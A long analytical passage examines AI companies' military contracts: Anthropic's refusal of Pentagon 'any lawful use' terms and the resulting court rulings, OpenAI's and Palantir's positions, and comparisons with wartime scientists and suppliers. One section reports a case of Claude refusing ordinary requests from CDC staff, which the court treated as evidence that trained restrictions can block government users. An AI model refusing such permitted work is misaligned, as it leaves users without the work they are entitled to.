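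The signers of the 2018 pledge have a further obligation because they gave their word. Turner rejects the defense that the contract only fails to forbid autonomous weapons and doesn't support them, because Google has given up the right to restrict such weapons and is supplying its best AI to a military that wants them. The defense has some force while the models can't run on a drone, but less for target selection, which an analyst can do at a desk with a slow model. Turner thinks a signer who stays should either explain publicly how that is consistent with the pledge, or withdraw from it and give reasons. Signers seem to owe at least that to the people who signed after seeing their names on the list.

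## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir answered the Pentagon

Anthropic refused terms like those in Google's classified contract two months before Google signed it, because it wanted to keep two written limits on the military's use of its Claude models. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, replied that a company should not limit an elected government, and tried to shut Anthropic out of defence work. OpenAI accepted the terms and said it had secured protections of its own. Palantir, whose software had helped bring Claude into military use, holds that technology companies have a duty to arm democracies.

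### The ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for defence users were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. For two years the Pentagon did not treat these bans as a security problem, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

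In autumn 2025 Pentagon officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the winter exchanging draft language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two red lines. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

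Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that bars a company from military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to the armed forces or as indispensable to them.

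Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which would have covered a parts maker whose accountants used Claude. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

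### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws that are challenged in different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. One went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco and the other to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. The judges reached opposite results, partly because the laws define the risk differently.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
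|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law that began in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted, as the judges saw it | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
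| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Hegseth had publicly accused the company of "arrogance". In the four-page memorandum that justified the label, Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also ruled that the government should have heard from Anthropic before punishing it, and that the company did not fit the law's definition of a risk. The Pentagon had first suggested that Anthropic might disable Claude mid-operation, but a model does not change once it is installed, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read what officers type into it. By the summer, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could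 buy AI from any supplier it chose.

The D.C. Circuit had been more deferential from the start, declining in April to suspend the label while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against managing military procurement from the bench in wartime. The court's final ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upheld the exclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that the 2018 law covers anyone who manipulates a product so as to deny its function, whatever their motive. He added that the Pentagon could not avoid the problem by keeping an old version,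 because it would soon need a newer one, which Anthropic would also have trained.

Katsas stressed what could go wrong in battle. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". He had some evidence for this, but it was thin. Lin had examined one incident the government relied on, in which Claude refused requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security users, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

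Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had spoken of "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She argued that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive, like the words beside it in the law, such as "sabotage." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that she did not think Congress had aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

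Her reading is more persuasive. Every large model is "a fundamental black box", as Rao called Claude at the hearing, and every developer trains restrictions into its models. If that is enough to make a supplier a security risk, the secretary can apply the label to any AI company he chooses. Anthropic differed only in having openly refused a term. The majority does have a good answer to the objection that Hegseth could simply have stopped buying Claude. Contractors had built it into products they sold to the Pentagon, so cancelling one contract would not have removed it. That explains a ban on Claude in military systems, but not Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, which Lin struck down.

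On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law stands in the meantime.

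### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal for the Pentagon's classified networks hours after Hegseth cut Anthropic off. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two red lines, and the company added a third against leaving high-stakes decisions about people to automated systems. It also accepted the use of its models for all lawful purposes. To reconcile the two, OpenAI relied on a set of protections that it described on its website:

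- The models would run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices.
- OpenAI would keep control of its own safety filters.
- Engineers with security clearances would stay involved.
- The contract would name the laws and policies that the Pentagon had to follow.

Some of these safeguards are useful. Keeping the models in the cloud makes it hard to put one inside a missile, though a model in a data centre can still choose a target and pass the coordinates to a weapon. A supplier with cleared staff has at least a chance of noticing misuse. Google, by contrast, agreed to adjust its filters at the government's request.

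The contract language was weaker than the red lines. The extract that OpenAI published barred the Pentagon from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy required human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. The clause therefore adds no restriction beyond those the Pentagon already has. OpenAI said that the contract referred to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it, but critics could not find that promise in the published extract.

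The first version of the surveillance clause seemed to leave room for analysing personal data bought from commercial brokers. After several days of criticism, Altman conceded that the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the two sides added language that barred the intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. The new language also excluded intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency from the deal unless they signed a further agreement. This was an improvement, but EFF still called the terms "weasel words", since an agency can collect a great deal about Americans while targeting someone else. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, pointed out that the deal did not give OpenAI the free-standing right to forbid a lawful use that Anthropic had wanted.

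In an internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day he lost his largest government customer, and he later apologised for the memo's tone. His description fits the clause on autonomous weapons better than the cloud restriction or the amended surveillance clause. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March, saying the company should have deliberated more before agreeing to the deal.

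OpenAI's timing is a good test of the replaceability argument. Anthropic's refusal did not leave the Pentagon without a model for even one day, but it did lead to public discussion of the terms. OpenAI probably went back for better terms only because journalists and its own staff could compare its contract with what Anthropic had turned down.

### Palantir and the duty to build

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, compared AI to the atomic bomb in a July 2023 *New York Times* essay. He opposed calls to halt the most advanced AI work and criticised engineers who were happy to build advertising systems but would not work for the armed forces. He argued that rival states would not wait while Americans debated whether AI weapons were proper.

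Palantir made the argument more bluntly in April 2026, in 22 points on social media summarising *The Technological Republic*, a book by Karp and a colleague. In the first point, the company said that Silicon Valley's engineers have an obligation to help defend the country because it made their success possible. It also said that "hard power in this century will be built on software" and that the open question about AI weapons is who will build them, and for what purpose. Palantir argued that if a Marine asks for a better rifle or better software, Americans should build it, even as they debate whether to send the Marine abroad.

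Palantir's main example of such software is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project that Google abandoned in 2018. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and intelligence reports on one map and marks objects that may be targets. An operator can propose a marked object as a target, and the software then suggests which aircraft or guns could strike it. A commander approves the strike. Emelia Probasco of CSET studied an American army corps that used the system and reported in 2024 that the corps's targeting cell of about 20 people could match the output of the roughly 2,000 people who did the job in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

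That gain in speed also means fewer people check each target. Palantir's engineers often work beside the units that use its software, adapting it to their needs. If such a unit commits a wrong, those engineers are much closer to that wrong than someone who wrote a general model, and Karp's doctrine does not change that. An order from an elected government may justify an act, but it does not make a wrongful strike right, and people who knowingly help with one are still complicit.

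In May 2025, 13 former Palantir employees published a letter against the company's work for the Trump administration. They wrote that Palantir had been founded on promises to protect civil liberties and democracy, and was now helping to undermine both. They did not object to defence work as such. Karp's argument depends on the government being armed being a democracy that respects its own limits, and his former colleagues no longer thought that was a safe assumption. If a duty to build for democracies exists, it weakens as the customer becomes less democratic, so an engineer who accepts it needs some way to judge when it no longer applies, which the 22 points do not provide.

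Karp's rifle is also a misleading example, because a rifle does roughly what the soldier expects, while a language model can fail in ways its user did not foresee. A gunmaker who knew that one shot in fifty missed its target would have to tell the army, and could reasonably refuse to sell the gun for use in a crowd.

### Who should set the limits

Government officials have appealed to democratic authority. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label in April, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and his department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. In the September ruling, Katsas likewise wrote that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk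 label on Anthropic*).

The elected government should make military decisions, and Amodei agreed in his refusal, writing that the government, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. But the government's right to decide how to fight does not entitle it to any particular company's help. The dispute was over whether a supplier that declines part of the work may keep the rest, and what the government may do to it for declining. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors.

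"Any lawful use" was also one secretary's policy, not an act of Congress. By late July a defence bill in Congress included a provision barring officials from labelling a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). If Congress passes the provision, it will have sided with Anthropic on that question. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former defence secretary Leon Panetta had already filed briefs supporting the company in the D.C. Circuit. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* describes its own brief as the only one filed there in support of the government.

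That brief makes a better argument, about power rather than elections, that a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk for an army even if it never intends sabotage. The danger is real. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, so one businessman privately decided what an army could do during a war. Michael made a similar claim about Anthropic, telling Lin's court that at a meeting in December 2025 the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, it was a bad proposal, because an officer under attack cannot wait for an executive to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

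A second worry is that a model may have limits the customer cannot see. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) reports that government lawyers at the San Francisco hearing raised the prospect of undisclosed guardrails that would impose the company's private morality on the military. Anthropic's two red lines were in the contract, and Claude's training did not enforce them. But the company does train values into its models, and a general is entitled to know which requests a model will refuse. A supplier can meet both worries by disclosing its limits before the customer signs and not changing them during an operation. The government can protect itself by never depending on a single supplier.

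Rivalry with China gives some reason to cross the red line on autonomous weapons, because an enemy can jam a drone's radio link and a person may react too slowly to a swarm. An unreliable weapon would not help much, though. The rivalry gives almost no reason to cross the other red line, on mass surveillance of Americans. Karp's argument about the race with China shows that someone should build good military software, but not that the builder should accept every use of it.

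If the law is the only limit on how a customer uses AI, the customer's own lawyers in practice decide what is lawful, often in secret. For years the National Security Agency collected the phone records of almost all Americans under a reading of the law that a secret court had approved. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden leaked the programme, a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. A supplier with "any lawful use" terms would have had no ground for refusing to help during those years. The law limits autonomous weapons even less, since the main American rule is the Pentagon's own directive.

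Anthropic's red line on autonomous targeting deserves more deference than its red line on surveillance. Anthropic says Claude is too unreliable to choose targets alone, and it is well placed to know, although the Pentagon also tests the models and could reach its own view. On surveillance, the company is mostly making a political judgement, and its engineers have no special knowledge of how much privacy Americans should have. It can decline the work for reasons of conscience, as a person can, but it cannot expect the government to treat its view as a rule for other suppliers, and it did not ask for that.

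### What Anthropic's red lines leave out

Anthropic told Lin's court that the measures that followed its refusal could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The refusal also brought the company new customers, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days. These facts don't show why Amodei refused, but the possible loss was large enough that a publicity stunt is an unlikely explanation.

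The line on surveillance protects only Americans. A database of every phone call in a foreign country, such as the one Israel's Unit 8200 kept on Microsoft's servers, would not cross it, and Anthropic's defence terms expressly allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. A company might reply that a government's power over its own citizens is uniquely dangerous, because it can use surveillance to avoid being voted out. This explains why the rule for Americans should be stricter, but not why there should be no rule for foreigners, who, like the people in Gaza whose calls Unit 8200 recorded, cannot vote against the government listening to them.

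Anthropic's line on autonomous warfare is provisional. In his February statement Amodei said that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. His position is coherent, but it depends on a judgement about present technology, whereas John Forge doubts that a weapons designer can ever justify the work. It also permits systems that recommend targets for a person to approve, even if an officer spends only 20 seconds on each name.

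Anthropic had accepted a good deal of military work within these limits. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny, media reports that Anthropic submitted to the D.C. Circuit described the company raising concerns with Palantir about how Anthropic's technology had been used in the operation. The Pentagon counted the inquiry against the company. Amodei later told officials that Anthropic had no objection to the use. A responsible supplier should ask how its product has been used, and it is troubling that the Pentagon took the question as a sign of disloyalty. But because Anthropic asked and then approved, it shares responsibility for that use.

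The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's ban. Because the ban allowed a six-month phase-out, Claude stayed in military systems. The *Washington Post* reported in March that the Maven Smart System, with Claude built into it, had suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. The military confirmed that it was using advanced AI tools and said people made the final decisions.

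On the first day of the war, a missile destroyed a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said more than 150 people died, most of them children. The *New York Times* reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found American forces responsible and had blamed out-of-date information about the site. No one has publicly established whether Claude played any part in choosing the target. Anthropic could not find out from its own records, because it cannot read officers' prompts or see the risk scores that the national security version of Claude records for each prompt.

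Even if Claude did help to choose the school, neither red line would have been crossed if an officer approved the strike. The red lines cover machines that kill without human involvement and governments that watch their own citizens. They do not cover a fast system that gives a tired officer a plausible but wrong target, which is the more likely way for a language model to contribute to civilian deaths today. A third term could have required the Pentagon to tell Anthropic whenever an inquiry found that Claude had contributed to a strike on civilians. Anthropic would have no veto over any operation, but it would have the information it needs to decide whether to keep supplying the model, and it would find it harder to plead ignorance afterwards.

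## Where the comparison with wartime scientists holds and where it fails

Critics sometimes compare people who build military and surveillance AI with people who served the Nazis, and a few of the builders have begun to ask whether the comparison fits. In April 2026, WIRED reported on unease inside Palantir. The A.V. Club's *Palantir employees are starting to ask* summarized the staff's worry as "Are we the baddies?", a line from a British comedy sketch in which an SS officer notices the skulls on his cap. Part of the unease came from not knowing what the company's role was. Fortune (2026) reported that after immigration agents shot Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, one employee wrote on the company's chat system, "We need an understanding of our involvement here". Futurism quoted a former employee who had thought Palantir's job was to prevent abuses: "Now we're not preventing them. We seem to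 be enabling them."

### Eichmann in an argument about AI

Outsiders tend to make the comparison more harshly. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, urged people to state their fears plainly. Its author, Nate Soares, leads an institute that warns of human extinction from AI. In the comments, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that people should also call those building dangerous AI systems evil. Others replied that doing something evil does not make someone an evil person.

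One commenter then raised Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, as a man who was evil even though he seems to have behaved decently at home. Another pointed out that historians no longer accept Hannah Arendt's portrait of Eichmann as an unthinking functionary. He hinted, and later confirmed, that her idea of careerism without moral reflection reminded him of staff at the leading AI laboratories.

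Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI on making AI systems behave as people intend, found the comparison abhorrent. The Holocaust had destroyed much of his extended family. He wrote that Eichmann directed the killing of millions of real people, whereas the deaths in this argument were hypothetical. The man who had hinted at the comparison, who is also Jewish, replied that it was deeply irresponsible to refuse every lesson from that history that might apply to one's own conduct. A moderate participant in the thread said that people who were going to make such a comparison should make it openly.

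Barak was right about Eichmann. Bettina Stangneth and other historians describe Eichmann as a committed antisemite who worked with more zeal than his orders required, which makes him a poor example of someone who does harm by failing to think. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, he was also a co-principal in the murders, unlike any engineer in this debate. But the general principle Barak's critic defends still holds, because one badly chosen example does not make the whole period irrelevant.

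Another commenter proposed Thomas Midgley and Edward Teller as closer parallels. Midgley developed leaded petrol and insisted it was safe. At a press conference in 1924 he washed his hands in the lead compound and breathed its vapour, although he had already had lead poisoning. Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, pursued the hydrogen bomb with great enthusiasm for the technical problem.

These suggestions suit the commenters' argument, which was about extinction, not military contracts. If an AI system killed everyone, its builders would have caused the deaths themselves, without an army or police force in between. Midgley was likewise at fault for recklessness about his own product, not as an accomplice, since the motorists who bought his petrol did nothing wrong. Teller's case is closer to military work because a government would have decided when to drop his bomb. But no government has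 used a hydrogen bomb in war, so his case cannot show how to divide the blame for an attack. A useful precedent for an engineer whose software helps an officer choose a house to bomb would involve a supplier whose customer committed the wrong.

### The museum and the historians

Some people think nobody should look for such a precedent in the Nazi period. In June 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called detention centres for migrants "concentration camps" and used the phrase "Never Again". Seven Holocaust museums, including Houston's and New York's, shared her concern for the migrants but objected that allusions to the Holocaust were out of place. Their joint statement is in Holocaust Museum Houston's *Why Holocaust Analogies Are Dangerous* (2019). On 24 June the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum in Washington went further, writing that it "unequivocally rejects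 efforts to create analogies between the Holocaust and other events", past or present, in a statement that Religion News Service (2019) printed.

In 2018 Edna Friedberg, a historian at the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, complained that politicians and commentators used the Holocaust to attack any policy they disliked, a habit she called "sloppy analogizing". Museum staff also wrote that comparing current events with Nazism is inaccurate and "offensive to its victims".

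A week later, hundreds of scholars asked the museum to retract its statement. *An Open Letter to the Director of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum*, published in The New York Review of Books, called the blanket rejection of comparisons "fundamentally ahistorical". The scholars argued that Holocaust education exists to alert people to dangerous developments, and that nobody can do that without pointing to similarities. More than 560 people had signed by mid-July, including the Paperclip historian Brian Crim, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019).

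Peter Gordon, who added his name later, made the philosophical argument in The New York Review of Books in January 2020. He wrote that historians rightly insist every event is different, but often go from calling events "different" to calling them "beyond comparison". People can only find that two events differ by comparing them against a common standard. And if the Holocaust were beyond all comparison, "Never Again" would mean nothing, because no later event could count as a repetition. Gordon observed that Friedberg had attacked careless analogies without considering whether there could be careful ones.

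The historians had the better argument. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum has itself exhibited a punch-card machine, and its curators wrote on the label that the technology helped the Nazi regime find its victims "quickly and efficiently". A database engineer who reads that label is likely to think about her own work, as the curators presumably hoped.

Michael Rothberg, whose idea of the implicated subject some AI researchers have borrowed, asks two questions about historical comparisons in *Holocaust Remembrance and the Ethics of Comparison* (The Massachusetts Review, 2024). The first is how far a comparison erases the differences between two histories, and the second is whether the person making it wants to divide people or build solidarity between groups of victims. The hint on LessWrong does badly on both, because it ignored the difference between a deportation office and a software company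 and shamed someone without quite accusing him. The Palantir employees' comparison does better, because they were questioning their own conduct on behalf of people their customer might have hurt.

### Eight cases side by side

The table compares the eight cases on eight features. "Knowledge" means knowledge of the main wrong, and "purpose" means whether the people involved shared their principal's aims. The entries are judgements, and they give a range where people in the same case behaved very differently.

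| Case | Government and aims | Contact with victims | Knowledge | Shared purpose | Contribution | Freedom to refuse | Legal at the time | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-2 engineers | Nazi state; conquest | Saw the prisoners | Full | In the missile, not the deaths | Large | Some; little by 1944 | At home only | American jobs, altered files |
| Unit 731 doctors | Imperial Japan; conquest | Killed them | Full | Yes | Did it themselves | Leaders chose the work | Army approved; against the laws of war | Secret immunity |
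| German suppliers | Nazi state; conquest and genocide | None to repeated camp visits | Full to disputed | Mostly profit; some zeal | Small to essential | Considerable | At home only | Two hanged, some jailed, many free |
| Los Alamos physicists | Democracy at war | None | Full by mid-1945 | Divided once Germany fell | Essential | High | Yes at home; disputed abroad | No charges |
| Surveillance in China | One-party state; repression | Mostly none | Strong evidence for some firms | Mostly profit | Tiny to large | High for foreigners | Mostly | American suits blocked |
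| Cloud services in Gaza | Elected state ruling occupied people | None | Microsoft should have known | Mostly profit | Large for storage, unclear for strikes | High | Contracts yes; use disputed | One partial cut-off |
| Google and the Pentagon | Democracy at war | None | Of the risks | Support for defence | Unknown | High | Yes | Too early to say |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Palantir | Democracy at war | None | Of the risks | Strongest at Palantir | Unknown; most direct at Palantir | High, at a price | Yes | Too early to say |

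The physicists' row covers only the Allied side, because the Germans delivered no bomb.

The American cases differ most from the Nazi ones in the government's aims and the checks on its power. Murder was a central aim of Hitler's government, and nobody inside Germany could lawfully stop it. An American judge could rule that the defence secretary had unlawfully punished Anthropic, and voters can remove the president who appointed him. Xinjiang is much closer to the wartime cases, since the police there answer to no independent court and have detained hundreds of thousands of people. But selling to a democratic government guarantees little to people who live outside that democracy. The inhabitants of Hiroshima could not vote in American elections, and most people in Gaza cannot vote in Israeli ones.

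Von Braun saw starving men in person, whereas an AI engineer sees rows of data. Distance lowers a person's blame only if it leaves her ignorant, and it can also make indifference easier. The Palantir employee had to ask colleagues whether the firm was involved in a killing, while the builders of the Auschwitz ovens never had to ask that about their own work. The employee really did not know, but the company had made such ignorance more likely by selling systems whose use most of its staff could not see.

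**Freedom to refuse.** The comparison fails here because people who work on AI can refuse more safely than the Germans could, which leaves them with less excuse for taking part. They still face some risks. Microsoft fired two workers in October 2024 for helping to organise an unauthorised vigil for Palestinian refugees, according to Fortune (2025). Palantir asks most departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage it, and many former employees own its shares, GBH (2025) reported. That helps to explain why only about a dozen people signed the 2025 letter against its work for the Trump administration, when the company had 4,000 staff. But nobody at Microsoft or Palantir has to fear the Gestapo, and most engineers there could find another well-paid job.

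*What punch cards teach us about AI risk* (2023), a software engineer's essay on IBM's history, argues that societies should not be afraid to enforce their existing laws against technology companies. This is good advice when a company breaks the law to get ahead of its rivals, but it offers less protection when the customer is the government. Dehomag, IBM's German subsidiary, broke no German law by processing a German census. Contract terms that allow "any lawful use" have the same weakness, though American law is far better than Nazi law.

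### Why Ishii's doctors are the wrong comparison

Unit 731 is the precedent that fits AI workers least. Its doctors infected prisoners and cut them open, so the deaths did not depend on a customer misusing their results or on anyone else's later decision. They also agreed to the atrocity itself. Ishii told new staff that the work was the reverse of a doctor's duty, and they stayed. The engineers who served Unit 8200 or built Maven may have agreed to something that later went wrong, or ignored likely harm, but there is no evidence that they accepted the killing of civilians as the purpose of their job.

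Someone who tested a weapon on unwilling people would deserve the comparison with Ishii. An engineer who worked alongside a police unit and tuned its software, knowing that everyone it flagged would be tortured, might deserve it too.

The people who contributed to Unit 731 from a distance are a more useful comparison, such as the professors who did contract research for the unit and the military policeman who filed the papers on four prisoners. A researcher who takes money to work on sorting faces by ethnicity, from a sponsor that is already locking up an ethnic group, has something in common with those professors.

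### Dehomag, IBM and the subsidiary problem

Dehomag, IBM's German subsidiary, is the closest wartime parallel to a company that sells data systems to police or intelligence agencies. Its product sorted records about people and had ordinary commercial uses. Dehomag supplied it to the state and kept it running.

American Heritage's *Hitler and IBM*, Frederick Allen's sceptical review of Edwin Black's book, concedes the most important point for responsibility, that Dehomag's employees always knew what customers were doing with its leased machines because the company customised them for each task. Black, writing in The Algemeiner's *IBM and the Holocaust* (2021), adds that repairmen serviced the machines on site twice a month and that each custom-printed card worked only once. Without new cards, he says, the machines would have been "like rifles without bullets". A supplier in that position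 can stop helping at any time by doing nothing. Microsoft could do the same, so its customised area for Unit 8200 resembles Dehomag's work more than Tesch's sales of insecticide.

Allen and Black disagree about the role of IBM's New York headquarters. Allen finds no proof that any American at IBM knowingly took part in Nazi crimes. By his account, Dehomag was wholly German-owned on paper by 1936, and Nazi loyalists took charge of it in 1940, while IBM kept its financial stake through an office in Geneva. After the pogrom of November 1938, IBM's president, Thomas Watson, wrote to Hitler to appeal for better treatment of minorities and warn that trade would suffer, but he misaddressed the letter and the post office returned it unopened. Black replied in American Heritage that Allen relied on second-hand knowledge and invented history.

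Whoever is right about IBM, its German subsidiary knew what its government customer wanted, while head office knew who the customer was, took an interest in the revenue and did not find out enough. Microsoft was in a similar position in 2025, and a later inquiry examined how open its Israeli managers had been. IBM has the stronger excuse for not acting after 1940, because it was losing control of a company in a dictatorship. Microsoft kept control throughout, but it deserves some credit for using that control to disable services, though late and to a limited extent.

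It is less certain how much the punch cards contributed to the murders. The German historians Götz Aly and Karl-Heinz Roth argued in 1984, before Black, that precise censuses helped the Nazis find Jews, as a review in the Los Angeles Times (2001) noted. Kistermann's *Locating the victims* (1997) examined the German censuses of 1925, 1933 and 1939 and argued that the authorities did not use the results in this way. The museum's encyclopedia article, also called *Locating the Victims*, likewise stresses paper records and local knowledge. Dehomag's role in sorting people by religion and descent is therefore well established, but its role in the killing is not. Similarly, the evidence about Microsoft is stronger for its role in the archive, which could not have existed without storage, than for its role in air strikes that other people planned.

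Dehomag is a worse guide to Google's 2026 contract. Dehomag printed punch cards for its customers, whereas Google supplies a general model that an officer applies to a particular task by typing a request. None of the Nazi-era suppliers in these cases sold anything so general. The later trials over aid to armies, in which judges worried about convicting sellers of fuel and bread, are more helpful.

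### Engineers who looked away

The V-2 engineers are a closer parallel for some individuals than for any company. Von Braun loved the technical problem, saw the government as a way to work on it, and carried on after he had seen what the work involved. Rotblat noticed a milder version of that attitude at Los Alamos. The Palantir engineers who adapt software beside a military unit are the most likely to face the same choice about whether to carry on, since they work closely enough with the user to learn when a target was wrong.

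But people who cite this parallel usually miss a difference in when the harm happens. The prisoners at Dora died making the missile, whereas the worry about military AI is what the customer does with it after delivery. Von Braun would have been just as complicit in the prisoners' deaths if no V-2 had ever hit London. An engineer can therefore learn from how von Braun responded to what he saw at Dora, but the suppliers are a better precedent for the responsibility that comes with a sale.

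Palantir shares the Israeli military's purpose more than Microsoft does. It is proud of its ties with that military, as IHRB notes in contrasting the two companies, and its chief executive has publicly defended Israel's operations. That doesn't mean anyone at Palantir wants civilians to die. Someone can want an army to win and be horrified by how it fights, and her blame then depends on what she does about it.

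### What Paperclip and the immunity deal are precedents for

Paperclip and the Unit 731 bargain were distinctive because American officials gave up the chance to hold wrongdoers to account in return for their expertise or data. Many people compare AI workers with the "Paperclip scientists", but the closer comparison is between those officials and the governments, universities and companies that now acquire people or data from a wrongdoer.

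If an American agency recruited the engineers who built the Xinjiang police platform, and kept their work there out of their files because it wanted their skill with large databases, it would be repeating Operation Paperclip. If a laboratory bought a face-recognition model that the Xinjiang police had trained on photographs of detainees, and promised in return never to say where it came from, it would be in the position of the Fort Detrick scientists, who paid for results they were forbidden to produce. Neither the agency nor the laboratory would need to have wished the victims any harm.

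The precedent does not cover ordinary military contracts, however objectionable their terms. Google gave up a means of preventing future wrongs when it accepted a clause denying it any veto, but it had no past crime for Washington to forgive. The Supreme Court's ruling for Cisco does not fit the precedent either, because the justices asked the company for nothing in return. Still, the ruling leaves the plaintiffs in a position somewhat like that of the Dora survivors, with serious allegations that no court has examined.

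### Whether any of this trivialises the Holocaust

Some comparisons with Nazi Germany trivialise it. *Authoritarian Recursions* (Oguz, 2025) groups Nazi schooling with the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films and current teaching software such as Duolingo, as examples of recurring patterns of authoritarian control. Oguz admits that the parallels may miss the technical complexity of modern AI. They also leave out compulsion, since German children could not opt out of the Hitler Youth after 1939, whereas people can stop using Duolingo whenever they like.

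Even careful comparisons face a more serious objection. People mention Dehomag in arguments about databases because everyone knows that the Holocaust followed, and the comparison attaches some of that horror to a programmer who has done nothing of the sort. It also has a practical drawback. As Barak's reaction shows, a person who is told he is like Eichmann stops listening.

Eurozine's *On the uses and disadvantages of historical comparisons for life* describes the legal scholar Samuel Moyn's objection to comparing Donald Trump with the fascists. He thinks such comparisons hide what is new in the present and let Americans overlook their own record. His objection is also sound for comparisons with wartime scientists. In the Vietnam War, the American-backed Phoenix Program kept computerised records of suspected members of the Viet Cong's political organisation, and its forces killed more than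 20,000 people, many on doubtful intelligence. An engineer on a targeting project could learn more from Phoenix than from Auschwitz, but hardly anyone in the AI debate mentions it.

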